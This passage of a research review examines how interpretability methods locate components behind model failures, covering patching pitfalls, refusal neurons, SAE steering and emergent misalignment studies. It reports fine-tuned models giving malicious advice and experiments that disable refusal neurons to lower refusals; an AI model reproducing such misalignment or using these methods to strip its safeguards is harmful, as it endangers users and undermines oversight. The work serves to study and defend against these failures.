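A patched model may be in a state that no prompt would produce. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes the model too far from activations that can actually occur, which is one reason to copy values from real runs instead. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof that copied values can cause the same problem. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a circle of radius r, with one run at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), measured from the center. Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the center. The same happens with almost any shape except a box lined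 up with the neurons' axes.

A patch that moves activations outside their natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues are more concerned about patches that open a pathway the model never normally uses. For example, suppose neurons A and B are never active together, so natural runs have (A, B) = (1, 0) or (0, 1). A later neuron computes max(0, A + B − 1), which is zero in every natural run, and pushes the model toward a harmful answer when active. Runs with A active fail for an unrelated reason. Copying A = 1 into a passing run with B = 1 turns the later neuron on, and the harmful answer appears. The patch seems to confirm that A causes the failures, although this pathway has never caused one in a natural run.

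### What a positive result establishes

A patch that changes the output shows that setting that component to that value is enough to change the output in those runs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this as finding a sufficient handle on the behavior. The result doesn't show that the component is necessary or that it is the only handle.

Restoring a behavior by patching a component also does not show that the relevant computation happens in that component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two. Copying the neuron's activation is enough to restore the completion because that activation already includes the head's contribution. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream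 after the last layer restores the next-token prediction in any transformer, but gives no information about where the computation happened.

Researchers can strengthen a patching result with further tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* requires strong evidence to show that a patch restores the behavior and an ablation removes it. Replacing the original circuit with a simpler one should also preserve the behavior, and the results should hold for new prompts. Patches from unrelated states serve as controls. Ablating a redundant component may leave the behavior intact even if the component matters, so failing the ablation test is weaker evidence than passing it.

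A component can pass all these tests without being faulty. If a model gives false answers about medicines, a neuron that correctly recognizes medical questions may be necessary and sufficient for those answers, because without it the model would write about something else. The tests can separate recognizing the topic from getting the facts wrong only if the passing prompt is a medical question that the model answers truthfully.

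## Do statistical rankings and causal tests pick the same components?

A statistical ranking can mistakenly place a component that has no effect on the behavior near the top (a false lead) or one that does have an effect near the bottom (a miss). Researchers find false leads by intervening on the top-ranked components. To find misses, they also have to intervene on low-ranked components, which few studies do.

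### Every component of a reward model, scored both ways

One experiment in *reward-lens* patched every component in its ranking, from highest to lowest. It used two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention block and an MLP, so there are 64 components per model. A reward model gives an answer a single score, r = w · h + b, where h is the final vector at the last token, w is a fixed direction and b is a constant. Since h is the sum of the components' outputs, each component's direct contribution to the score is w · (its output).

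The observational score was the size of that contribution. It isn't a suspiciousness score, because it doesn't measure how often a component is active or whether its activity differs between passing and failing runs. For the causal test, the library ran the model on the better of two answers, copied in one component's activations from the worse answer, and measured the change in r. The table shows the rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

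| Quality being judged | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |

For helpfulness in Skywork, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention block (6.09).

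The paper's explanation is that late MLPs are redundant, because other paths make up for them, while nothing can make up for an early layer. That can't be true of the last MLP, because only normalization comes after it. It may contribute about the same amount to both answers, so swapping its activations changes little. Answer length could also matter. The library stops copying where the shorter answer ends, but the model computes the score at the last token. If the better answer was longer, its last token never received a copied value, so patching the last MLP would do nothing. A change in an early layer could still reach that token through later attention.

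Each correlation also comes from a single pair of answers. Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, while computing their direct contributions took 10 seconds. The largest patching effect, 30.31, is nearly five times the average gap between better and worse answers on helpfulness (6.4), so that patch may have pushed the model into a state it doesn't normally reach. The experiment is a good reason not to treat direct contributions as causes, but it provides little evidence about rankings based on pass and fail labels.

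### Failing to avoid a word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of why models use words they have been told to avoid, is a closer match to fault localization. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, 2,500 questions, each with one natural one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. Rana counted a run as a failure if the model's most probable answer contained the word anyway, which happened on 624 questions.

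Rana then checked how often two possible warning signs appeared in failing and successful runs. The scores in the table are computed from those rates, with each sign treated as a component.

| Sign | Failing runs | Successful runs | Ochiai | DStar | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" | 89.6% | 92.6% | 0.467 | 173 | 0.492 |
| The instruction made the word more probable | 27.2% | 12.8% | 0.336 | 42 | 0.680 |

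Attention to the forbidden word was slightly more common in successful runs than in failed ones, though it seems a natural explanation for using the word. Ochiai and DStar still rank it first because it appears in nearly every run, and so in nearly every failure. Tarantula ranks a rise in the word's probability first. That sign is more informative, but it is already close to being the failure itself. The first version of the study proposed types of failure without checking how often their signs appeared in successful runs.

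Failures were more common when the forbidden word was the obvious answer. Without the instruction, the model gave the word an average probability of 0.80 on questions it failed once the instruction was added, and 0.39 on the others. To control for this confounder when looking for the layers responsible, Rana compared runs in which this probability was similar. Where it was at least 0.8, the last layer's MLP raised the forbidden word's logit by 12.4 in failing runs and 9.7 in successful ones, while the last layer's attention lowered it by 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. Without the instruction, the two groups looked nearly the same.

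Rana then used patching on 250 of the questions, replacing the residual stream at the start of the answer with its value from the same question without the instruction, one layer at a time. In the first 18 layers, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 0.38 in successful runs. In failing runs, patches in the later layers lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the instruction had been making the word more likely.

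The recorded activations and the patches both point to the late layers, but some of this agreement is automatic. A patch after the last layer always restores the other run's prediction, so the 0.38 only measures how much the instruction had suppressed the word. The more informative patches, two layers earlier, raised the probability by at most 0.07 in successful runs, so the last two layers could still suppress the word using information about the instruction from other positions.

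Patching a single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10. Rana didn't patch the MLP outputs, where the recorded difference between failing and successful runs was largest, so we don't know whether that difference causes the failures.

### A million candidates and 500 tests

Patching 64 components is feasible, but patching a million neurons on hundreds of prompts isn't. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, dealt with this by using statistics to choose which neurons to test. They studied ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and looked for neurons that make the models refuse harmful requests. Their search had three stages:

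1. Screen about a million neurons by comparing activations on harmful requests that the model refused with activations on safe requests that it answered. Keep those with a difference more than three standard deviations from their layer's average. This left 1,800 to 2,300 per model.
2. Test the 500 highest-ranked candidates. For each one, replace its activation with its average on safe requests, and measure how much less likely the model becomes to open with a refusal on 250 harmful requests.
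3. Hold the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and repeat both stages twice, to find backups that had been compensating for them.

Li and colleagues ran the same test on 300 control neurons that weren't on the candidate list but were spread across the layers in similar proportions. They confirmed a candidate only if its effect was unusually large compared with the controls'. Because 500 tests will produce some large effects by chance, they also applied a false-discovery correction intended to keep false positives to 5% of the confirmed neurons.

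Every refused request in the screen's comparison was harmful and every answered one was safe, so only the causal test can separate neurons that recognize danger from neurons that produce a refusal.

Li and colleagues confirmed 48 to 130 neurons per model over three rounds. Most of the 1,800 to 2,300 candidates never reached the causal test, so dividing the confirmed totals by the number of candidates would understate the screen's accuracy. In the first round, 34 to 76 of the 500 neurons tested passed, an average of 11%. Roughly nine in ten of the strongest statistical candidates therefore failed the causal test, although some may have had effects that were too small to detect or were hidden by backups. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the neurons that Li and colleagues eventually confirmed.

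In all ten models, disabling the confirmed neurons together lowered the refusal rate, including on a separate set of harmful requests, and barely changed general abilities. In some models, however, the usual refusal phrases disappeared but a judge still counted most of the answers as refusals. This is to be expected, because the causal test measures only how likely the model is to open with a standard refusal.

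Liu, Li and Wu (2026) found something similar in *Perturbation Probing* with a different screen, which combines a neuron's change in activation with its weights. Disabling about 50 neurons changed the format of most refusals but almost never made the model comply. How well their ranking agreed with their causal tests also depended on the model. The top-ranked neurons had a strong effect in a Qwen model and none in a Gemma model.

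### When the same screen finds almost nothing

Li and colleagues repeated the search with harmful images. They paired each image with the same neutral question so that any sign of danger had to come from the image. The percentages in the table are based on the assumption that they tested all 500 candidates in the first round.

| | Harmful text | Harmful images |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed neurons per model | 48 to 130 | 0 to 9 |
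| Confirmed in the first round, all ten models | 539 | 22 |
| Share of tested neurons confirmed in the first round | 10.8% | 0.4% |
| Effect of disabling them, on new data | Fewer refusals in all ten models | Small and inconsistent |

Two models had no image neurons that passed the test. One rarely refused these images, so there was little refusal behavior to trace, but the other, Gemma-4-31B, refused more than 90% of them.

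Causal tests, like correlations, can give results that hold only for the data tested, and this happened with one of the confirmed image neurons. Disabling it lowered one model's refusal rate by 40 percentage points on images like those used to find it, but had no effect on new ones. More than 80% of the harmful images came from one source, so the neuron may have responded to something particular to that collection.

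Li and colleagues conclude that safety is concentrated in a few neurons for text and diffuse for images. As a second check, they removed whole directions from the activations of five models. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions lowered refusals by 5 points and removing 50 lowered them by 6, while for images the drops were 33 and 53 points. The image effect also grew more than the text effect in the three other models where they measured both. But removing random directions from Qwen2.5-VL also lowered image refusals, by 11 and 25 points, so the effect beyond chance grew only from 22 to 28 points. The text effect was below 10 points in all four of these models, so it is weak evidence that five directions capture text safety. It was much larger in the fifth model, GLM-4.1V (48 points with five directions and 52 with 50), but that model refused too few images for a comparison. The neuron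 counts are more convincing. If a behavior is organized like image safety, a suspiciousness ranking could predict failures well and still contain almost no neuron that matters by itself.

### Steering with correlated latents

The strongest case for correlation comes from research that uses it to choose which parts of a model to change. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) recorded each SAE latent's highest activation while a model wrote an answer, and correlated it with whether the answer was good. They then steered toward the latents with the highest positive correlation, one from each layer, and set the steering strength for each to its average activation in good answers.

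In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, rose from 52.2% to 55.5%, and the share of harmful requests refused rose from 46.6% to 73.8%. Choosing the latents required no gradients or interventions.

In another version of the method, Cho and colleagues tested each selected latent individually and kept it only if it improved the results. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of 31 latents passed for refusing harmful requests and 24 of 31 for MMLU, but only 5 of 31 for MMLU-Pro, a related exam. Most of these rates are far higher than the 11% for safety neurons. However, they tested only the best latent in each layer, and a latent needed only to improve on the unsteered model.

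In their controls, steering with random latents gave 6.3% on MMLU, and steering with latents chosen from shuffled labels gave 6.2%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the control steering must have damaged the model, which makes the controls easy to outperform. The improvement over the unsteered model is better evidence than the improvement over these controls.

The refusal result had a side effect in one run at normal strength, where the share of safe requests that the model refused rose from 2.4% to 21.9%. The selected latents evidently make the model refuse more often in general, which is a causal effect but not the same as recognizing harm.

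A suspiciousness ranking looks for components associated with failure, and Cho and colleagues had much less success steering with these. Steering away from the single latent most associated with wrong answers left MMLU accuracy unchanged. Steering away from one such latent in every layer cut accuracy on a social bias test from 75.4% to 12.2%. This steering also changes answers in which the latents are inactive, so the results don't show that ablating them would fail too. But success with latents that predict good answers may not carry over to latents that predict bad ones.

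### Other rankings that passed a causal test

An earlier method compares two versions of a model instead of two sets of runs. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through a model before and after safety training and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed. They then copied the top 20,000 neurons' activations from the safer version into the less safe one as it wrote answers. This recovered over 90% of the improvement in safety. Copying the activations of 20,000 random neurons, matched by layer, had no effect.

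The match between ranking and effect is impressive, but the experiment's design made it easier to achieve. The safety training could only rescale the activations of MLP neurons, whereas ordinary training can change every weight. The whole difference between the two versions therefore lay in the components Chen and colleagues ranked. The top neurons also made up 3% to 6% of all the neurons in each model, too many to examine one by one.

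The statistic closest to a suspiciousness score is the difference in how often a latent is active in two kinds of answers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) included it among four rankings used for steering. The success rate was 9 to 31 percentage points higher with steering than without it, across three tasks and two models.

They also checked whether the order of the latents mattered. For each ranking, they kept the top 50 latents, drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the mixed sets worked better than the top 100, though in 32 attempts a few could do so by luck. Adding lower-ranked latents whose directions resembled those of the top ones improved steering by only 0.5 to 1.8 points for the frequency ranking. Mistakes in the order therefore seem to matter little when steering with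 a hundred latents at once, though they would matter more to someone looking for one cause.

### Detecting something and acting on it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer one reason why activity can be a poor guide to effects. They calculated which 20 tokens each latent's direction would promote most if it fed straight into the output. They then gave the latent two scores:

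- The input score is the share of the tokens on which the latent is most active that appear in this list.
- The output score is how much more probable the list's leading token becomes when the latent is strongly increased on a neutral prompt.

One study gave input and output scores to 100 random latents from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. Most latents did not score high on both. Early layers had high input scores and near-zero output scores, late layers had the reverse, and middle layers were low on both. One latent, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering toward it did nothing useful, and stronger steering made the model repeat the word "school". Another latent, which promoted words about hair, had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. Steering toward it produced fluent text that mentioned hair.

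A suspiciousness score could therefore rank a latent that detects dangerous words above one that makes the model write a dangerous answer. Arad and colleagues show that an intervention that takes little compute can help. On a steering benchmark, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The two- to threefold improvement in their abstract is relative to lower scores that other researchers had reported. Prompting the model instead scored over 1.07 in both layers.

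The output score takes only one extra run per latent, but it detects only effects that show up in a short list of words, and many deceptive answers contain no characteristic words. Latents in the middle layers, which have low scores of both kinds, may matter most for such behavior.

Activity can also fail to predict causal effect when the prompts change. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 latents that are each active mainly for one person's name. Rewording the prompts substantially weakened the latents' causal effects even when their activity stayed much the same. Among ten latents, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56), but a correlation that strong would arise by chance almost one time in ten.

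### Using a cheap ranking and measuring its misses

A ranking is useful mainly because it reduces the number of tests. Testing a million neurons on 250 requests would take 250 million patched runs. Li and colleagues needed 200,000 per round to test 500 candidates and 300 controls.

We estimate that neurons selected by the screen were about 20 times as likely to pass the test as neurons chosen at random. Of the 500 candidates tested, 54 (10.8%) passed. For that many to pass, the false-discovery correction requires p-values below about 0.05 × 54/500, or 0.0054. The p-values assume that the controls' effects follow a normal distribution. If they do, about 0.5% of the neurons outside the candidate list have effects large enough to pass.

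But 0.5% of a million neurons is about 5,000, far more than the 48 to 130 confirmed in any model. The 5,000 is a rough estimate, because real effects may not follow a normal distribution and some of the larger ones would be due to the particular requests used. Testing more control neurons could give a more direct estimate. Even if none of the 300 control neurons had a large effect, the true rate could be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), or up to 10,000 missed neurons.

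A better approach is to plan from the start to test a random sample of the components below the cutoff, so that the researcher can estimate how many the ranking missed. Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons and the causal test confirms 50 of the top 500. The researcher also tests 1,000 neurons drawn at random from the remaining 99,500, and two pass. That suggests the ranking missed about 199 neurons and found only about 20% of those that matter. With just two successes the estimate is imprecise, and the share could be from about 7% to 68%. If most of the misses are just below the cutoff, sampling more heavily there and weighting the results to correct for it would make the estimate more precise.

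Testing neurons one at a time still misses those that matter only in combination. To check for them, a researcher can disable every neuron the search found and measure how much of the behavior remains. When Li and colleagues did this with the text neurons, five of the ten models still refused most directly harmful requests, so something else in those models also produces refusals.

A researcher looking for the source of misaligned behavior could therefore use a suspiciousness ranking to choose a few hundred candidates, test them along with a random sample of the rest, and check the confirmed ones on new prompts. The ranking is much less useful for identifying a single responsible component, since Guo and colleagues found that the top-ranked latent rarely had the strongest effect. Most of these studies concern refusals, exam answers or word choice, although OpenAI has compared statistical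 rankings with causal tests on misaligned models.

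## What has been found in models that show misaligned behavior?

Most of what researchers know about the components behind misaligned behavior comes from models that they misaligned on purpose, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this broad effect of narrow training "emergent misalignment."

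Emergent misalignment is a convenient test case for fault localization because the failures are frequent, a grader can recognize most of them, and the original model is available for comparison. A model that deceived people rarely and subtly would lack all three advantages.

### From two million latents to ten

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice gave robbing a bank as its first suggestion. To measure misalignment, the researchers used 44 prompts and had GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it was. They counted answers graded 4 or 5 as misaligned.

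They then searched for the cause with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that had 2.1 million latents:

1. Run GPT-4o on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and calculate how much each latent's average activation changed. Average the changes over nine misaligned models.
2. Rank the latents by their increase and keep the top 1,000. Each latent's number is its rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest increase.
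3. Steer the original GPT-4o toward each of the 1,000 latents at a fixed strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
4. Steer toward each of these 40 as strongly as possible while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Keep the ten with the largest effects.

This method is the closest large-scale analogue to fault localization on a misaligned language model. Steps 1 and 2 are observational, and steps 3 and 4 are causal tests. A suspiciousness ranking would compare failing runs with passing runs rather than compare two models, but the same causal tests could follow it.

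The final ten latents ranked #10, #31, #55, #89, #249, #269, #274, #340, #401 and #573 by size of increase. The ranking was informative, since four of the ten came from the first 100 latents and only six from the next 900. But none of the nine latents with the largest increases was in the final ten.

Wang and colleagues tested only 0.05% of the latents, so we don't know how many causes the ranking missed. If one in every 100,000 untested latents could steer the model just as strongly, the ranking would have missed about 21.

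Latent #10 had the strongest effect. Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona latent because it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unrestricted persona. Steering toward it made GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

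Steering toward different latents produced different kinds of misbehavior. Steering toward the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while steering toward #31, a latent for sarcasm and satire, did cause factual errors. No single latent reproduced the mix of misbehavior in any of the fine-tuned models. This suggests that several latents contribute, so formulas that assume a single fault are a poor fit.

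### Latents that become less active

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) applies the same procedure to the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after fine-tuning. The latent with the largest fall, #-1, was also the best candidate. Steering toward it reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in every misaligned model. The next nine most effective latents ranged from #-66 to #-950.

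Latent #-1 is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's answer, and OpenAI interprets it as part of the model's normal helpful persona. Steering the original model away from latents like this one caused relatively little misalignment. These latents seem to protect against misalignment, so restoring them prevents failures, but losing them alone causes few.

An ordinary suspiciousness ranking would find a protective latent only if the list of components included "this latent is inactive" as an entry, as in the earlier example of a component that triggers refusals.

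### The same search in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice gave them misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. To rank the latents, the researchers compared each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so that changes caused by the subject would mostly cancel out.

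That precaution matters because training on good data can also increase latents related to misalignment. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), Arditi and Chen were surprised by how much these latents increased in a model trained on good medical advice, although the increase was larger after bad advice.

Even with the precaution, most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had labels unrelated to alignment. Many detected particular tokens or the structure of a conversation. Vetter and colleagues therefore chose about 30 latents per model whose labels mentioned things like jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. Of the 126 they chose, 25 caused misalignment when the researchers steered toward them. A latent's rank did not correlate with the size of its effect.

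They also steered toward 50 random latents from the same top 200 in each model. In the three models with reported averages, this produced misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. So the activation ranking produced a pool that contained some causes, but finding them depended heavily on the labels. The labels were more useful here than rank within the pool, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed that labels can mislead.

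### Activation compared with attribution

OpenAI's researchers saw two weaknesses in ranking latents by activation change. The latents that change most may not cause the behavior, and the method needs a second, well-behaved version of the model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) tests a ranking that uses good and bad answers from a single model.

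They took a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. For each latent, they used attribution, the gradient-based method, to estimate how much its activity on the prompt had raised the log-probability of each answer. The latent's score was the difference between the two estimates, averaged over the pairs.

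For example, suppose a latent's activation on a prompt is 3 above its average. If each extra unit raises the log-probability of the bad answer by 0.2 and lowers that of the good answer by 0.1, the attributions are 0.6 and −0.3, and the score is 0.9. An equally active latent that raises both log-probabilities by 0.2 per unit scores zero. Activity alone couldn't distinguish these latents because activations on the prompt are the same whichever answer follows, while the gradient depends on the answer.

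Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered with the top 100 latents from this attribution ranking and the top 100 from the older ranking, which compared activations in the misaligned model and a separate aligned model. GPT-5 graded the answers. More latents from the attribution ranking could steer toward or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

They repeated the experiment, this time with 148 pairs, on a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Attribution again did better in both directions.

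The same latent ranked first by attribution in both experiments and had the strongest effect of any latent in either list. Steering toward it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, since the aligned model started with no misaligned behavior. The latent is most active on heated political argument, and steering toward it produces aggressive, extreme text, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature. They hadn't expected two such different failures to share a latent.

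### Two differences at once

The result favors attribution, but the two rankings differ both in what they measure and in what they compare:

| Measure | Comparing two models | Comparing good and bad answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Tested | Not tested |
| Attribution | Not tested | Tested |

A suspiciousness ranking belongs in the top right cell, so this experiment doesn't show how well one would do. Some of the activation ranking's disadvantage may come from comparing two models, because fine-tuning changes many latents that are unrelated to the failures. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the activation ranking to do even worse when fine-tuning teaches a model a wider range of behaviors.

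Attribution itself probably explains some of the gap too, since Guo and colleagues found that it beat activity-based statistics within single models, although they tested it on ordinary tasks.

The missing test would be fairly easy to run. One could rank the latents by how much more active they are in the bad answers of the same pairs, then steer with the top 100. The activations would have to come from the answers' own tokens, so the list would include latents that only react to harmful text.

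Thirty-five pairs may also be too few for two million latents. If every latent's average activation differed between the two answers in each pair, and the direction of the difference were random, about 500 latents would be more active in the bad answer in at least 28 of the 35 pairs (80%). With 148 pairs, we would expect no latent to reach 80% by chance. Sparse latents are often inactive in both answers, which reduces the number of chance matches, but we would still need a causal test to rule out the rest.

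### Did these latents cause the original failures?

Steering toward a latent shows that its direction can produce misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model may have produced them in another way. Vetter and colleagues got a misalignment rate of 62% by steering Gemma 3 27B toward one latent, while the highest rate from fine-tuning was 35%, so the effects of steering and fine-tuning differed, at least in degree.

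Steering the misaligned model away from a latent is a more relevant test. The latents that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not suppress it consistently across the three subjects, but another Gemma 2 latent reduced it to about 1% for all three subjects. A researcher who ranked latents only by how much misalignment they induce would choose the wrong ones to explain these models' failures.

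Ablation is a stricter test than steering because steering also acts on inactive latents. Arditi and Chen set ten chosen latents to zero in one layer of Llama and Qwen, which significantly reduced misalignment while the answers stayed coherent. Some misalignment remained, so these latents were an important part of the cause but not all of it.

Wang and colleagues also found that steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona latent, before any fine-tuning, made the wrong answers in the training data more probable. Fine-tuning trains the model to make those answers more probable, which helps explain why it would increase the latent's activity. Together with the increase they measured and the effect of suppressing the latent, this makes a good case that the latent contributed to the original failures.

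*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning not only shifts a model toward bad characters but also damages its general ability to simulate different characters. If so, a search for latents that represent bad characters would miss part of the cause.

### Blocking latents during training

Preventing certain latents from changing during training tests more directly whether a model needs them to become misaligned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *BLOCK-EM*. They took the 250 latents whose activation increased most after training on bad financial advice and the 250 whose activation decreased most. They then used steering tests to select 20 that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

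They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × blocking loss

For each selected latent that had increased, the blocking loss adds max(0, z − z₀)², where z is the latent's activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in the original model. If z₀ is 0.5 and training raises z to 0.8, the penalty is 0.09. If z falls to 0.4, there is no penalty. For latents that had decreased, the loss adds max(0, z₀ − z)² instead. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

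Without the penalty, 40% of answers to new prompts were misaligned. With λ = 1,000, this fell to 21% with almost no increase in incoherence. With λ = 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. With λ between these values, penalizing the same 20 latents reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six training subjects. The models still learned to give the bad advice in the training data nearly as well as they did without the penalty, so it didn't simply stop them from learning.

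Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried blocking other sets of 20 latents:

| How they chose the 20 latents | Effect of blocking them |
|---|---|
| At random | No reduction in misalignment |
| Largest changes in activation | Partial reduction |
| Steering tests on latents with large changes | Much larger reduction |

This comparison is better controlled than the one between activation and attribution, because all the sets contain the same number of latents from the same layer, and the last two start from the same pair of models. The outcome is also not a steering test, so the steering-based selection had no built-in advantage. The results show that the activation ranking finds some latents that matter, and that causal tests improve the selection considerably.

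The 20 latents seem to cause the misalignment jointly, which a search for a single responsible latent would have missed. Misalignment fell sharply when the blocked set grew from ten latents to 13, but blocking only the three added latents had little effect.

Misalignment returned with longer training. After two passes through the data with λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty was close to zero throughout, so this happened even though the selected latents had stayed near or below their permitted levels. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then replaced the activations in layer 20, which contains the blocked latents, with the original model's at every token of the answer. With this replacement, none of the answers were misaligned, and only 2% were refusals. The changes in later layers therefore couldn't produce the misalignment by themselves.

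A new search in layer 20 found other latents that could steer the model somewhat, though less than the original 20. Blocking both sets kept misalignment lower during long training. The original latents were important in short training, but the model could become misaligned without them. The components that cause a failure in one training run may therefore differ from those that cause it in another.

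### Suspiciousness formulas remain untested here

No published study appears to have used Tarantula, Ochiai or a similar formula to rank the components of a misaligned language model. In the most recent use of these formulas on AI models, a robot-arm study published in November 2026, Kanwal and colleagues scored regions of space rather than model components. Eniser and colleagues scored neurons in image classifiers, as did Hashemifar and colleagues.

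A study of misaligned models would need to compare several formulas, because different formulas can flag neurons in different layers. On one of the networks that Eniser and colleagues tested, DStar placed most of the suspicious neurons in the early hidden layers, while Tarantula did not.

The most closely related studies that compare good and bad answers from the same language model are about hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true. *H-Neurons* (2025) describes classifiers that use a small set of neurons to predict whether an answer is hallucinated. For one of the six models, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 71.5% to 91.1% across four sets of questions. This is good evidence that these neurons can be used to predict hallucination, even on kinds of questions that the classifier was not trained on.

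Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this approach on two small Gemma models. Their tests included whether the same neurons appeared when they resampled the data, and whether intervening on those neurons had more effect than baseline interventions. They concluded that the neurons were not uniquely localized, so being able to detect hallucinations from a set of neurons doesn't show that the hallucinations come from those neurons in particular.

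*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) comes closest to fault localization because it scores each neuron separately, by how often its activation is higher in a hallucinated answer than in a correct one. Researchers could read signs of medical hallucinations from neurons but could not control the hallucinations through them. A ranking for misalignment might do better, since false statements aren't the same as malicious ones.

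### Rare failures and unreliable graders

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that emergent misalignment is a relatively easy case. They already knew what the misbehavior was, had prompts that produced it, and needed little sampling to see it. Rare failures would make every step harder, starting with collecting bad answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing argue that attribution works best on answers the model produced itself, which is a reason to sample bad answers even though writing them by hand would be quicker.

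Grading errors also become more damaging as failures become rarer. Vetter and colleagues cite a test of a similar judging setup in which the judge agreed with one human annotator on 91% of answers and with another on 93%. That level of agreement is acceptable when a third of the answers are misaligned. But suppose only 100 of 10,000 answers are misaligned, and the judge is wrong on 8% of the misaligned answers and 8% of the harmless ones. It will mark 92 misaligned answers and 792 harmless ones as failures, so only about 10% of the recorded failures will be real.

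The table shows how this affects three components. The first causes the misalignment and is active in exactly the 100 misaligned answers. The second, a bluntness latent, is active in 1,000 harmless answers, 600 of which the grader mistakes for misaligned. The third is active in every run.

| Component | ef | ep | nf | np | Ochiai | Tarantula | DStar | Op |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 92 | 8 | 792 | 9,108 | 0.309 | 0.992 | 10.6 | 92.0 |
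| Bluntness | 600 | 400 | 284 | 8,716 | 0.638 | 0.939 | 526.3 | 600.0 |
| Always active | 884 | 9,116 | 0 | 0 | 0.297 | 0.500 | 85.7 | 883.0 |

With correct labels, the cause would have a perfect Ochiai score. Here, Ochiai ranks bluntness well above the cause, which scores barely higher than an uninformative component. DStar and Op rank the cause last. Tarantula still ranks it first, but in a real model, Tarantula would probably give many rare, irrelevant latents equally high scores.

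An error rate of 8% may be too high for ordinary answers, since graders and people probably disagree mostly about borderline cases. If the grader wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless answers, it would produce about ten false failures, and the cause's Ochiai score would be 0.91. Researchers should therefore check the grader's false-positive rate on typical harmless answers, because overall agreement with people can hide it.

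It would also help to have a person read the flagged answers. In the example, checking all 884 and correcting the labels would raise the cause's score to 0.96. Wang and colleagues did a smaller check of this kind, reading a sample of high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned. Using a second automated grader is less work. If its errors were independent of the first grader's, counting only the answers that both flagged would leave about 85 real failures and 63 false ones, but two language models may well mistake the same blunt answers for malicious ones.

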